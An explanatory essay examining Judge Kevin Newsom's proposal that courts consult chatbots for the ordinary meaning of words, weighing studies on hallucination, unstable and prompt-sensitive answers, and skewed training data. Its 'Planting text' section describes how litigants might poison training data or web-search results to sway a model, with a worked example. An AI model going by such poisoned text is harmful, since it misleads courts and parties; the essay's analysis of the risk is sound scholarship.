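# Judge Kevin Newsom's caveats about judges consulting large language models

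## The Snell case and Newsom's proposal

In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, suggested that courts might ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT what ordinary words mean. He did so in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict words. Newsom expected many readers to condemn the idea as heresy, and he described four risks as well as the benefits he saw. Legal scholars have since argued over both. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) count his opinion among a series of proposals to let LLMs help interpret contracts and statutes, and conclude that the models are not yet ready for use in judges' chambers.

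### The trampoline and the policy

*Snell versus United Specialty Insurance Company* was a small insurance dispute. Branch (2024), who wrote the court's opinion, set out the facts. James Snell ran a landscaping company, Outdoor Expressions, in Fairhope, Alabama. The Weston family hired him to convert an above-ground trampoline to a ground-level one, which Snell said they thought would look better and be sturdier. Much of the job was ordinary yard work, such as pruning and removing trees, planting shrubs, laying sod and setting up a sprinkler system. For the trampoline, he dug a pit, installed a drain and a pump, and built concrete-block retaining walls to keep the sides from eroding or collapsing. He topped the walls with a decorative wooden cap, took the trampoline out of its box, put it together and set it in the hole.

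Some years after Snell finished the job, according to a later lawsuit, a girl fell off the trampoline and struck her face on the wooden board around it. Her father sued the Westons, then added Snell and the trampoline's manufacturer. He accused Snell of building something unreasonably dangerous. In January 2021, Snell's insurer, United Specialty Insurance Company, refused to defend him. His liability policy covered only injuries arising from operations listed on its schedule, and the only entry was "Insured performs landscaping." United argued that the claim arose from assembling and installing a trampoline, not landscaping. Snell sued United for breach of contract and bad faith.

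The policy did not define "landscaping", so the two sides disputed its meaning. The trial court considered several dictionary definitions and held that the common, everyday meaning did not include installing a trampoline. Snell appealed, and the parties continued the dispute before the Eleventh Circuit.

### Why the everyday sense of a word matters

Ordinary meaning is the sense that everyday speakers give a word. Courts apply it to constitutions, statutes and private documents such as contracts, unless the text indicates a special or technical sense. Newsom took his statement of the rule from *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, who defend it on the ground that the people subject to rules understand and apply them in everyday life. The argument is especially strong in insurance, where the company writes the policy and the customer is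 subject to its terms. In Colorado, courts read a policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would, and the insurer has a duty to write the critical parts in plain English, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026).

Newsom is a textualist, a judge who decides what a legal text requires from its words rather than its drafters' aims. He called himself "unabashedly a plain-language guy", and attorneys described him in much the same way in Law360's *The 'Colorful' 11th Circ. Judge Behind Unusual Use For AI*. Textualists disagree about a good deal, but according to Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, they share a commitment to reading a text as an ordinary or reasonable reader would, and most treat how such a reader would understand it as partly a question of fact. If it is, a judge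 can look for evidence of that understanding, and the debate becomes which kinds of evidence are good.

Newsom consulted several dictionaries, as is customary. He quoted two of the definitions in Snell's brief. Dictionary.com defined landscaping as improving the appearance of land by planting things or altering its contours, and Wikipedia defined it as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". Newsom added Merriam-Webster's definition, which required altering the plant cover of a natural landscape, and Oxford's, which covered changing an area's contours, adding ornamental features or planting, all to improve how it looks. Snell's pit and walls fit easily within the Wikipedia definition but are hard to fit within Merriam-Webster's.

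Newsom tried to draw one test from the four and could not. Requiring the improvement to be natural would rule out walkways and accent lights, which seemed to him to be landscaping. Requiring an aesthetic purpose would rule out regrading a yard to keep water away from a basement. He had once done that at his own house, and although it did not improve the view, he "definitely thought" he was landscaping. He then looked at the photographs of Snell's work in the court record. Nothing in them struck him as landscaping, but he could not say why, and he distrusted a decision based on a gut reaction.

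### Two questions and four answers

In frustration, and on what he called a lark, Newsom told one of his law clerks that he wondered what ChatGPT thought. The clerk asked it, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that the word refers to altering the visible features of an area of land, typically a yard or garden, "for aesthetic or practical purposes". Its examples included planting trees and grass and installing paths, fences and water features. Newsom found this more sensible than he had expected. It matched his own sense that people use the word for more than plants, and for useful as well as decorative work.

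Newsom was wary of liking a definition because it agreed with him, so he and the clerk then asked ChatGPT what he called the ultimate question: "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered yes, it "can be considered a part of landscaping", because installing one is a deliberate change to the look and function of the space.

Newsom put the same two questions to Bard, a chatbot that Google has since replaced with Gemini. Bard's answer to the first was longer but similar in substance. It covered vegetation, ponds and "hardscape" such as patios and retaining walls, and its sample projects happened to include several things Snell had done for the Westons, such as building a retaining wall and installing a sprinkler system. The second answer was different. It said the trampoline counted as landscaping under a broad definition (any change to the visible features of land)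 but not under a narrow one (the planting and care of vegetation). The output ended by describing the question as a matter of opinion with no right or wrong answer.

Newsom wrote that both chatbots' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". This is accurate but obscures a difference between the answers. One chatbot said yes, while Bard was noncommittal and in effect left him with the same puzzle as the dictionaries had. He acknowledged in a footnote that Bard was more equivocal, and he printed all four answers in an appendix. In hindsight, he thought the first, general question was the better one to ask.

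### Where such an answer comes from

A chatbot's definition looks like a dictionary entry but is generated differently. Waldon and colleagues explain that a language model takes some words and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "For a long time I went to bed", a well-tuned model gives a high probability to "early" or "late" and a low one to "crackers".

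The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In training, many examples of real text are run through the model, and the weights are adjusted each time to improve its predictions. This text is called training data, and much of it comes from the internet. Newsom cited an estimate of 400 to 500 billion words for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. With enough text and enough weights, a model trained only to predict the next word also learns rules of grammar and learns to represent the same word differently in different contexts.

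After that first stage, the developer turns the model into a usable chatbot through post-training. This means training it first on selected examples of instructions with good responses, and then on ratings of responses by people or other AI systems. The ratings push the model towards the kind of answer the raters liked. Newsom's account of the technology covers only the first stage.

The clerk's question became part of a prompt, the text given to the model to continue. Chatbot developers usually put hidden instructions before the question, such as to be helpful and balanced. The model calculates probabilities for the first token of a reply. The software selects one token, adds it to the text and feeds the extended text back into the model to get the next one, repeating this until the reply is complete. A different way of selecting tokens, or a slightly different prompt, can produce a very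 different reply.

Nothing in this process counts how often people have used "landscaping" for trampolines or anything else. The answer reflects common usage only to the extent that the model's weights do after the developer has adjusted them using examples and ratings. Newsom conceded that it is next to impossible to identify the training data behind a particular answer. ChatGPT's definition, Bard's definition and the Wikipedia definition in Snell's brief all contain the phrase "visible features of an area of land", which hints at a source, though Newsom did not remark on it. The overlap does not prove that either model was repeating Wikipedia, but it makes it harder to treat the chatbots' answers as two new pieces of evidence about how people talk, since Newsom had already read that definition in the brief.

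### How the court decided

None of this affected the outcome. Branch wrote that the court did not need to decide what "landscaping" meant, because Snell would lose even if the word was ambiguous and the court read it in his favour. On his insurance application, he had ticked "No" when asked whether he did "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Alabama's supreme court treats an insurance application as part of the policy, and a federal court applying Alabama law must follow that rule. Nobody disputed that a trampoline is recreational equipment. Snell had therefore disclaimed the work he wanted covered, so United owed him neither a defence nor payment, and his bad-faith claim also failed.

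Newsom joined that opinion in full, although he thought the Alabama court had misread the state's statute. He said he had already spent many hours on the meaning of the word before he saw that the application offered an "off-ramp." The chatbots' answers, if anything, favored Snell, but Snell lost on other grounds.

The concurrence also does not bind later courts, and a lawyer who cites it is citing one judge's thoughts on a question his court left open. It still drew attention. One of United's attorneys said in a Carrier Management report (2024) that he had never seen a judge use an AI program to examine the common meaning of terms in an insurance policy. Newsom returned to the idea later in 2024 in a second concurrence, in the robbery case *United States v. Deleon*.

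Colorado Lawyer describes some later cases in which judges considered Newsom's proposal. In a 2025 appeal in Washington, D.C., over a dog left in a hot car, a dissenting judge cited Newsom while using ChatGPT answers to show that the danger was common knowledge, a question about what people know rather than what a word means. In March 2026 a federal court in Illinois heard a defamation claim over statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. The defendants offered a chatbot's answer to show that "groomer" could innocently mean a man on his wedding day. The court rejected this argument and added that Newsom had not envisioned this use of AI.

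### What Newsom proposed

Newsom's proposal was modest and heavily hedged. He wrote that judges who start from ordinary meaning "should consider—consider—whether and how" LLMs "might—might—inform the interpretive analysis" (the repetitions are his). He described his position as "a pretty firm 'maybe'". He wanted the LLMs' answers to serve as additional data points alongside dictionaries, the context of a sentence and the semantic canons, which are conventional rules for reading legal language, such as giving every word some effect.

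Newsom claimed five benefits for LLMs. They learn from the language of ordinary people, in sources ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, and he thought this was the best argument for them. They can use context to distinguish a bat in an attic from a bat in a baseball player's hands. They are inexpensive and open to anyone, including the people whose contracts are in dispute. A judge can publish the exact question and answer, as he did. He also thought LLMs were better, on balance, than the newer methods of surveying the public or counting word uses in large collections of text.

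Newsom also described four risks. He acknowledged that any of them could prove a "deal-killer", though he doubted it. First, an LLM can hallucinate, that is, present a false statement as fact. Second, its training data leave out speech that never reaches the internet, so they may under-represent people in poorer communities, perhaps especially minorities and rural residents, who have less internet access. Third, lawyers and judges might try different models and rephrase their questions until they get the answer they want, and litigants might try to corrupt the training data. Fourth, consulting a chatbot about the meaning of a word might start the courts on a path to "robo judges", with algorithms resolving human disputes.

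## False, varying and hand-picked answers

Newsom called hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to give false answers, "among the most serious objections" to judges consulting large language models. He recalled a lawyer caught using ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited nonexistent cases. He replied that the technology was improving "at breakneck speed", so false answers would become rarer. He also found them most worrying when a question had one specific answer, and less so when a judge asked what a word generally means. And he pointed out that human lawyers mislead courts too, sometimes by mistake and sometimes by shading the facts or leaving out cases that hurt them. He concluded that hallucination is, at worst, a reason not to trust a chatbot blindly, just as a conscientious judge would not blindly trust a lawyer.

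### Invented cases and wrong definitions

Invented cases still turn up in court despite better models. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites a March 2025 count of eleven court opinions in thirty days that mentioned material AI had made up. Errors have also appeared in judges' own orders. Two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that were full of errors. They acknowledged that people working for them had used AI tools on the orders, in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025.

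The withdrawn orders weaken Newsom's conclusion, which relies on someone in the judge's chambers checking what the chatbot produced, though they involved drafting and citations rather than the meaning of words. None of this refutes his prediction, because more people were using the tools, so the number of errors caught could rise even if the error rate did not.

A wrong definition is harder to check than a wrong citation, because anyone can look up a case and find that it does not exist, while a mistaken account of how people use "landscaping" reads just like a correct one. Newsom is probably right that a chatbot has fewer facts to invent when it defines a word, but the errors that remain are the kind a busy judge is least likely to notice.

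*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 15 models with those of ordinary people. It used 138 short insurance disputes that earlier researchers had put to more than 1,300 American speakers of English, with about 30 answers to each. Every dispute quotes a policy, describes a loss and asks whether the customer is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand a key term. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, matching the majority 83% of the time, while a program that always answered "covered" would have scored 61%. The 83% is generous, since the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between a yes and a no. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her floor and walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage,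 but only 17% of the people said she was covered.

In a study described by Purushothama and colleagues, Martínez compared how judges, lawyers, laypeople and LLMs answered questions from decided American cases. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. If that is right, an error rate of one in five or six does not justify preferring a judge's unaided instinct. But judges still have reason not to treat a single answer as conclusive, especially since nothing in the answer reliably shows whether it is wrong.

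The comparison with lawyers is the weakest of the three replies. A judge knows which side a lawyer is on, and an opposing lawyer is paid to find the mistakes. Nobody does that job when a judge consults a chatbot in chambers. Waldon and colleagues add that a company's private model cannot be "called to the stand", because the other side may be unable to question the same version under the same conditions. Nielsen and colleagues also worry about anchoring, in which a first answer, even an arbitrary one, pulls later judgments towards it. They expect judges to consult chatbots mostly in hard cases, as Newsom did, when a judge is least sure and the model may be most likely to fail.

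### Thirty answers about a robbery

Newsom's second experiment came in September 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*. According to Rosenbaum (2024), Joseph Deleon asked for cigarettes at a convenience store and handed over $10. When the cashier opened the register, Deleon pointed a handgun at him across the counter. He left about a minute later with the cash and $40 worth of stamps. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines raise a robber's offence score by two levels if anyone "was physically restrained" to help carry out the crime, and the trial judge had applied that increase.

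The appeal court upheld the increase because it was bound by earlier Eleventh Circuit decisions, which applied the increase whenever a robber left victims no alternative but to comply. All three judges thought those decisions were wrong. In her own concurrence, Rosenbaum looked up "restrain" and "physically" separately, combined the definitions and concluded that the restraint must act on the body. She counted five other federal appeal courts that required more than a pointed gun and an order, and four that, like her own, did not.

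Newsom noted that no reputable dictionary he knew of defined the whole phrase "physically restrained". He thought LLMs might help, since the meaning of a phrase such as "white noise" is not the sum of its words. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", and it answered that the phrase means limiting someone's movement with physical force or a device. Claude, a chatbot from the company Anthropic, gave much the same answer. But when he asked Claude again, its answer was slightly different, whereas a printed dictionary would have given the same definition both times. He said the change "rocked me back on my heels a little bit".

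On 9 August 2024, in what he called a "humble little mini-experiment", Newsom put the same question ten times each to the free versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, opening a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. He printed all thirty answers. They varied in length and examples, but he found a "common core": physical restraint requires tangible force, applied by bodily contact or by a device or instrument. That matched the result Rosenbaum had reached with dictionaries.

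He explained the variation in two ways. The technical explanation was temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. If a model gives one word a 60% chance of coming next and another 40%, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the odds stay at 60 to 40. At 0.5, the more likely word's chance rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At zero, the software is meant to pick the more likely word every time. Chatbot companies usually leave some variety in, which helps people who are brainstorming or drafting. One of Newsom's clerks used a more technical interface to ask an OpenAI model the question at a temperature of zero, and the answer was again much the same.

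Newsom also explained the variation in the models' answers by comparing it to the way people talk. If you asked every speaker of American English what "physically restrained" means, their wording would vary but their answers would share a core, and that core is the ordinary meaning. He therefore came to see the models' variation as a virtue.

### What the agreement is worth

The technical explanation is sound but incomplete, because answers can still vary at a temperature of zero. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, the same generation of models that Newsom used, on 500 hard questions they wrote based on real cases. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments and asked who should win. With the temperature at zero and the wording unchanged, the models sometimes picked different winners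 when the same question was repeated. This does not show that Newsom's definitions were unstable, because choosing a winner is a bigger task than defining a phrase.

A deeper problem with the analogy to speakers is that a model's answers vary for a different reason. People use words differently because they have lived different lives and heard different English, whereas Claude's ten answers differ because the software drew ten times from the same model's probabilities. A developer could remove most of that variety by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, without any change in how people speak. Newsom's thirty answers also came from only three models, which had probably learned from much of the same internet text.

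In Newsom's own appendix, all ten of Gemini's answers open with the same sentence, about a person's freedom of movement being restricted "by another person or object against their will". Newsom had said he could guarantee that people in the street would not repeat one another verbatim.

The common core is also less tidy than Newsom made it out to be. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as a form of physical restraint, and a robber can do that by standing in a doorway, without touching anyone or using a device. This matters because Rosenbaum's list of decisions that took the broader view of the guideline includes one in which robbers blocked a victim's path and another in which a robber blocked a bank's doors. None of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat, which gives Newsom's reading some support but leaves the judge to decide the hard part of the case, whether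 fear of a weapon can physically restrain someone.

Newsom wrote that consistent answers would give more confidence that a model was getting at the "correct" response. Repeating a question can show whether a model's answers are stable, but stable answers can still be wrong. In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the trampoline question from *Snell* ten times each. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini leaned towards no all ten times. A judge who had repeated the question on only one of them would have come away confident in an answer that depended on the choice of model. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published *Snell*, but Newsom did not report asking the new model.

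Repeating the question is still better than asking once, because a judge who asks once could get any one of several answers. Waldon and colleagues report that the researchers Lee and Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. The answer was yes 68 times, that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense 18 times, and that it could be landscaping if certain conditions were met 14 times.

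### Rewording the question

In *Snell*, Newsom called the risk of people shopping among models or rewording their questions "an evergreen issue". Lawyers and judges can already hunt for a helpful dictionary, and nobody proposes giving dictionaries up. He thought LLMs were probably less open to manipulation, if judges fully disclosed their research.

Newsom also suggested that judges ask for a word's general meaning rather than a verdict on the facts, try different prompts, report those prompts and the range of answers, and check whether the results hold across several models. In *Deleon* he followed most of this advice, but he used only one wording of the question.

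Waldon and colleagues tested how rewording Newsom's questions might have changed the answers. They used Ministral 8B, a small, downloadable model released in October 2024, and set the temperature to 0.1 with a fixed random seed so that others could repeat the test exactly. Newsom's original questions produced answers much like the ones he had received. The researchers then added "If not, what would you call it?" to the trampoline question, and the model answered that such an installation is "not typically considered" landscaping. They also changed the *Deleon* question to ask what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained". The new answer listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically.

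The trampoline result is more troubling, because a judge could add those words innocently. The other result is less of a reversal than the researchers suggest, since a question about kinds of meanings invites a longer list. They tested one small model on two phrases, took a single answer to each prompt and looked for wordings that would change the result. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept. It shows that a neutral-looking prompt can change an answer, but not how often this happens.

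Larger studies give a better idea of how often answers vary with wording. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, took five contract disputes and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that answers were considerably sensitive to wording across models and training methods, though some of the paraphrases changed more than the style. Their own experiment kept the content fixed. They asked about each of the 138 insurance disputes in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", adding a "not", or asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. They tested 15 models, which made 2,070 pairs of a model and a dispute. The model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of those pairs.

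That figure makes the models look worse than they would if a judge used them. One of the nine wordings asks whether the model disagrees that the customer is not covered, which the researchers admit is hard even for people. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes, or 91%, and under at least eight in about half. The weaker models did much worse. Three of them gave one verdict for all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, which the researchers compare to a stopped clock. Most of the 15 models had little post-training because the researchers wanted to test Newsom's argument that a huge amount of training text is enough to teach a model how people use words.

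These models are now old: GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others from 2024 or earlier. Purushothama and colleagues also report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who collected new human answers and tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, rewording made relatively little difference, but its answers still did not match people's closely enough. Newsom predicted rapid improvement, which has happened for stability but, so far, less clearly for accuracy. This is awkward for a judge who looks for a common core in the answers, because a steadier model can more easily produce one even when ordinary readers would disagree with it.

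Newsom could fairly object that most of these studies asked for a verdict on the facts, which he advises against. Only the reworded *Deleon* prompt asked for a general meaning. General definitions may well vary less, but partly because they leave more undecided, as the thirty answers left open the question of the gun.

### What disclosure can reveal

In *Deleon*, Newsom published his question, the answers, the model names, the date and the number of attempts. This was more open than the usual practice, since judges rarely explain how they chose one dictionary definition over another. Critics can test what he published, and the studies by Waldon and by Nielsen both started from his prompts.

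But disclosure reveals only what the user chooses to include. A lawyer can try forty prompts and print only the best one, which will look as neutral as Newsom's. An opponent can check a selective dictionary quotation against the same edition and a few other dictionaries, but the number of possible prompts is unlimited. Waldon and colleagues note that software can now search for effective wordings automatically.

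Even with an honest record, others may not be able to repeat the exchange. Companies change their models and hidden instructions, often without notice. Most chat services do not reveal the temperature or the random number used for a particular answer, and some carry over material from a user's earlier chats. Waldon and colleagues therefore recommend using models that anyone can download and run, and keeping a full record of the version, settings, prompts and answers. They also advise using several models and prompts, checking specific claims independently and consulting experts.

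Nielsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the chat window, which shows one answer at a time and gives no sign of how others might have differed. Comparing thirty answers means opening thirty chats and copying out the text. They reran Newsom's tests with ChainForge, a free research tool that sends several versions of a prompt to several models at once and saves everything in a file that others can open. A tool like this makes honest testing quick enough for a busy court, but it makes shopping for an answer just as quick unless the court requires the whole file.

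Courts may struggle to enforce even a simple disclosure rule. Nielsen and colleagues looked at 20 recent filings before California judges with rules on AI use and found no lawyer who disclosed using it. Perhaps none of them had used it, but the researchers suspect that lawyers and judges don't disclose their use for fear of looking careless.

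## Missing speech and corrupted training data

If a model's training data leave out how some people talk, its answers will too, even if a judge asks the same question thirty times. Newsom gave this objection its own heading in the Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). He wrote that people in poorer communities, who have less internet access, may write less of the text that models learn from, so their understanding of a word may not get "counted".

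Newsom replied that models also learn from text that began on paper and was later put online, where he saw less reason to think these communities were at a dramatic disadvantage. He added that anyone worried about missing documents has "bigger fish to fry", since dictionary editors rely on written sources too. He called the risk real and serious, but neither fatal nor insurmountable.

The reply about paper is doubtful, because books, newspapers and government records came mostly from people with schooling and access to a publisher, and no archive holds what a landscaper in Fairhope says to his customers. The comparison with dictionaries has more support. Henderson, Ho and colleagues (2024) warn in *Corpus Enigmas and Contradictory Linguistics* that corpus linguistics, which studies meaning by counting how words are used in large collections of text, may capture the usage of an elite rather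 than the general public. If so, the problem affects written evidence generally, including the text used to train chatbots.

### How a sense of a word disappears

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 80% of speakers use a word in one sense and 20% use it in another, but people in the second group each write a quarter as much as people in the first. For every 80 pages from the first group there are 5 from the second, so the second sense accounts for 5 of every 85 written uses, or about 6%.

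A chatbot can shrink that share further. Even if it gave the second sense in 6% of its answers, matching the text, a judge who asked ten times would more likely than not miss it every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the second sense would appear in only about 0.4% of answers. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models do not choose a sense in a single draw.

Newsom could answer that ordinary meaning is how people use words "in the main", so missing a sense used by 20% of speakers does little harm. That answer holds only if the majority also writes most of the text. If 60% of speakers used the second sense but each wrote a quarter as much as the others, they would supply just 27% of the text, and a chatbot would probably give the minority's usage as the ordinary one. The same error can occur when a sense that is rare nationwide is the usual one where the parties live.

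Newsom found an example of this himself. Merriam-Webster defines "toboggan" as a long, flat-bottomed sled, a sharp decline or a stocking cap, and marks the last sense as chiefly Southern and Midland. When Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it gave only the sled. In the South, where his court sits, a shop that insures its toboggans is more likely to be selling hats than sleds.

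Newsom concluded that "context is king" and that judges may need to adjust their questions. But a judge can't ask about the cap unless he already knows about it. The example also weakens his point that dictionaries share the flaw, because the dictionary listed the regional sense and where people use it. Still, this was one question about one word, and a newer model might well mention the cap.

Older texts raise a similar problem. Textualists give words the meaning they had when lawmakers or the parties adopted the text. Snell's policy dated from 2017, so this was not a problem in his case, but Newsom noted that courts often need to know what a term meant in 1787, 1868 or 1964. The Constitution, for instance, guarantees the states protection against "domestic Violence". Readers in 1787 understood this as riots and uprisings, but in most modern text the phrase means abuse at home. Newsom hoped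 that engineers would find a way to limit a question to a particular period. He also wondered whether the internet contains enough old writing to show how people used words before the internet existed.

Judges can use AI more safely for old texts by having it gather historical sources, which they can then read for themselves. In the Lawfare essay *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) oppose treating a chatbot as a source of ordinary meaning, but they think AI research tools can be excellent at gathering such sources.

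### Speech that developers filter out

Newsom blamed the gap on internet access, but developers also discard speech that reached the internet. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 open collections of training text for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. A program labelled each document by the variety it most resembled. Excluding one collection limited to educational material, African American Language made up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents.

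Even those shares are probably too high. Three native speakers checked a sample from one collection and found no identifiable features of African American Language in more than half of the texts. Many were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the text that did resemble it came from companies' social media accounts.

Filters make the shortage worse. Developers use them to remove pages that look offensive or badly written, but most of the 16 filters the researchers tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. In one collection, filtering with a list of banned words cut the share of African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07%.

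This evidence concerns grammar, such as "He be driving", more than word meanings. It also comes from open collections, not the private data behind ChatGPT. Many people who use this grammar also write mainstream English online, so the tiny share of documents containing it doesn't show that few of the writers use it. But the evidence still counts against Newsom's reply about digitized paper, because putting more text online will not help if a filter then removes it.

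### Whose answers the models resemble

These gaps matter to a judge only if they affect the models' answers. The insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues pooled its human speakers, so it cannot show whether the models were closer to some groups than to others. The nearest evidence concerns what people consider reasonable rather than what a word means.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. Half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the others gave the amount they thought ideal. The models broadly tracked the human answers. Across all the questions, though, every company's models answered more like men than women, white people than others, people of 45 and over than younger people, and graduates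 than people without a degree. The differences were modest, and the researchers seldom found a strong match with one group on any single question.

The study is also relevant to Newsom's practice of repeating a question, because the models' answers varied much less than people's on most of the questions. Most of the models gave 24 hours as the answer to the landlord question. A judge could therefore mistake a model's consistency for agreement among the public.

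*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) compared how models, laypeople and legal professionals from elite law schools answered the same questions. Most models' answers were closer to the laypeople's, at least when the models answered in the role of a person. This is some evidence against the worry that chatbots merely repeat what lawyers think. But an average can hide differences between groups, so a model that is closer to the average layperson than to lawyers may still match some groups of laypeople better than others.

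### A tuned product

Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, objects to a more basic assumption. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that people wrongly take ChatGPT or Claude for "a lookup engine for American English". He says this ignores how developers train and tune the models to produce the kind of output Newsom received. Even perfectly representative training data would not resolve his objection, because post-training later changes how the model answers.

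Curl and colleagues describe how a model might respond if it had not been trained to give sensible answers. Asked "What is landscaping?", it might continue with "What is hiking? What is baseball?" because lists of questions are common online. Or it might imitate a rude commenter and call the user an idiot. ChatGPT's definition seemed sensible to Newsom partly because OpenAI had given the model this training.

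A small and unusual group of people supplies the examples for post-training. Curl and colleagues list academics, industry researchers and data workers abroad, and say that other AI models now produce much of the material. They give the example of "delve", which some users noticed ChatGPT uses far more than Americans do. The essay attributes this to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. Although this is a habit of style rather than a wrong definition, it shows that a few workers' usage can outweigh that of millions of people whose writing went into the earlier training.

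The size of the effect is hard to predict. Purushothama and colleagues tested several models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. Before that training, one of Meta's Llama models favoured the customer in 80 of the 138 insurance disputes, and afterwards in none. Google's Gemma moved the other way, from 39 disputes to 131. A majority of people favoured the customer in 84. Each pair of models had learned from the same internet text, so the text alone cannot explain the verdicts.

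Ho is right that a chatbot does not simply look up how Americans talk, but tuning can bring its answers closer to people's as well as push them away, so untuned models are not necessarily better evidence of ordinary usage. For the largest Llama model, the same kind of training raised the share of variation in human answers that the model could account for from 25% to 52%, using the best wording for each version.

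Purushothama and colleagues think a model asked for a definition probably imitates what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums, rather than working out a meaning from how people use them. Both chatbots' definitions of landscaping shared a phrase with Wikipedia, which fits this view. If they are right, the gossip and comment threads Newsom valued contribute less to a definition than he supposed.

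### Planting text

Newsom also asked whether a litigant might deliberately corrupt the training data so that a model gives an answer that helps their case. He called this a real concern but "hardly insurmountable", partly because most models have a training cutoff, after which no new text enters their data. He gave GPT-4's cutoff as September 2021 and argued that polluting the data retroactively would be difficult, if not impossible.

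The dates in his own case are less reassuring. United refused to defend Snell in January 2021, eight months before that cutoff, and the appeals court did not rule until May 2024. Either side would have had time to publish pages about trampolines and landscaping. Developers also keep releasing models with later cutoffs, so a party to a slow case can plant text and cite a new model the following year. An insurer could start even earlier, because it knows which words its policies use long before a customer sues.

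Web search weakens the reply further. When a chatbot searches the internet before answering, a page can influence the answer as soon as the search finds it, whatever the model's training cutoff. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that a handful of planted documents can sway systems that look up text in this way. Search does help a court in one way, since chatbots usually link to the pages they used and an opponent can inspect them. But even honest pages can distort the result. A chatbot that searches today for whether a trampoline counts as landscaping will probably find Newsom's opinion and may repeat the answers he printed in it.

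Newsom's other technical reply was that the amount of data made it "almost inconceivable" that someone could secretly add enough text to change the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more than 400 billion words. But the total matters less than how often the disputed phrase appears. Suppose a collection contains a billion pages, 10,000 of them use a certain phrase, and a litigant plants 1,000 more. The new pages make up about 0.0001% of the collection but 9% of the pages with the phrase. If the original pages were split 52 to 48 between two senses, the planted ones could reverse the majority.

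For a word as common as "landscaping", 1,000 pages would hardly matter. Newsom's reply is therefore strong for everyday words, which dictionaries already define, but weaker for less common phrases, such as the one he asked about in *Deleon*.

Recent research also casts doubt on Newsom's assumption that a huge dataset dilutes bad text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) report joint work by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that a small, roughly fixed number of malicious documents can affect a model's behaviour however much other text it learns from. The study did not test word meaning, so it does not show that a litigant could change a chatbot's answer about "landscaping". Shifting a definition may well be harder, since every honest use of the word would counteract the malicious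 ones. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### When the AI company is a party

An AI company could skew a chatbot's answers without planting web pages, because it controls the post-training, the hidden instructions and the filters on what the chatbot may say. Newsom recognised that these companies might be litigants. He doubted that a company would think it good business to corrupt its own product for a single case, and he suggested asking several models to reduce the risk.

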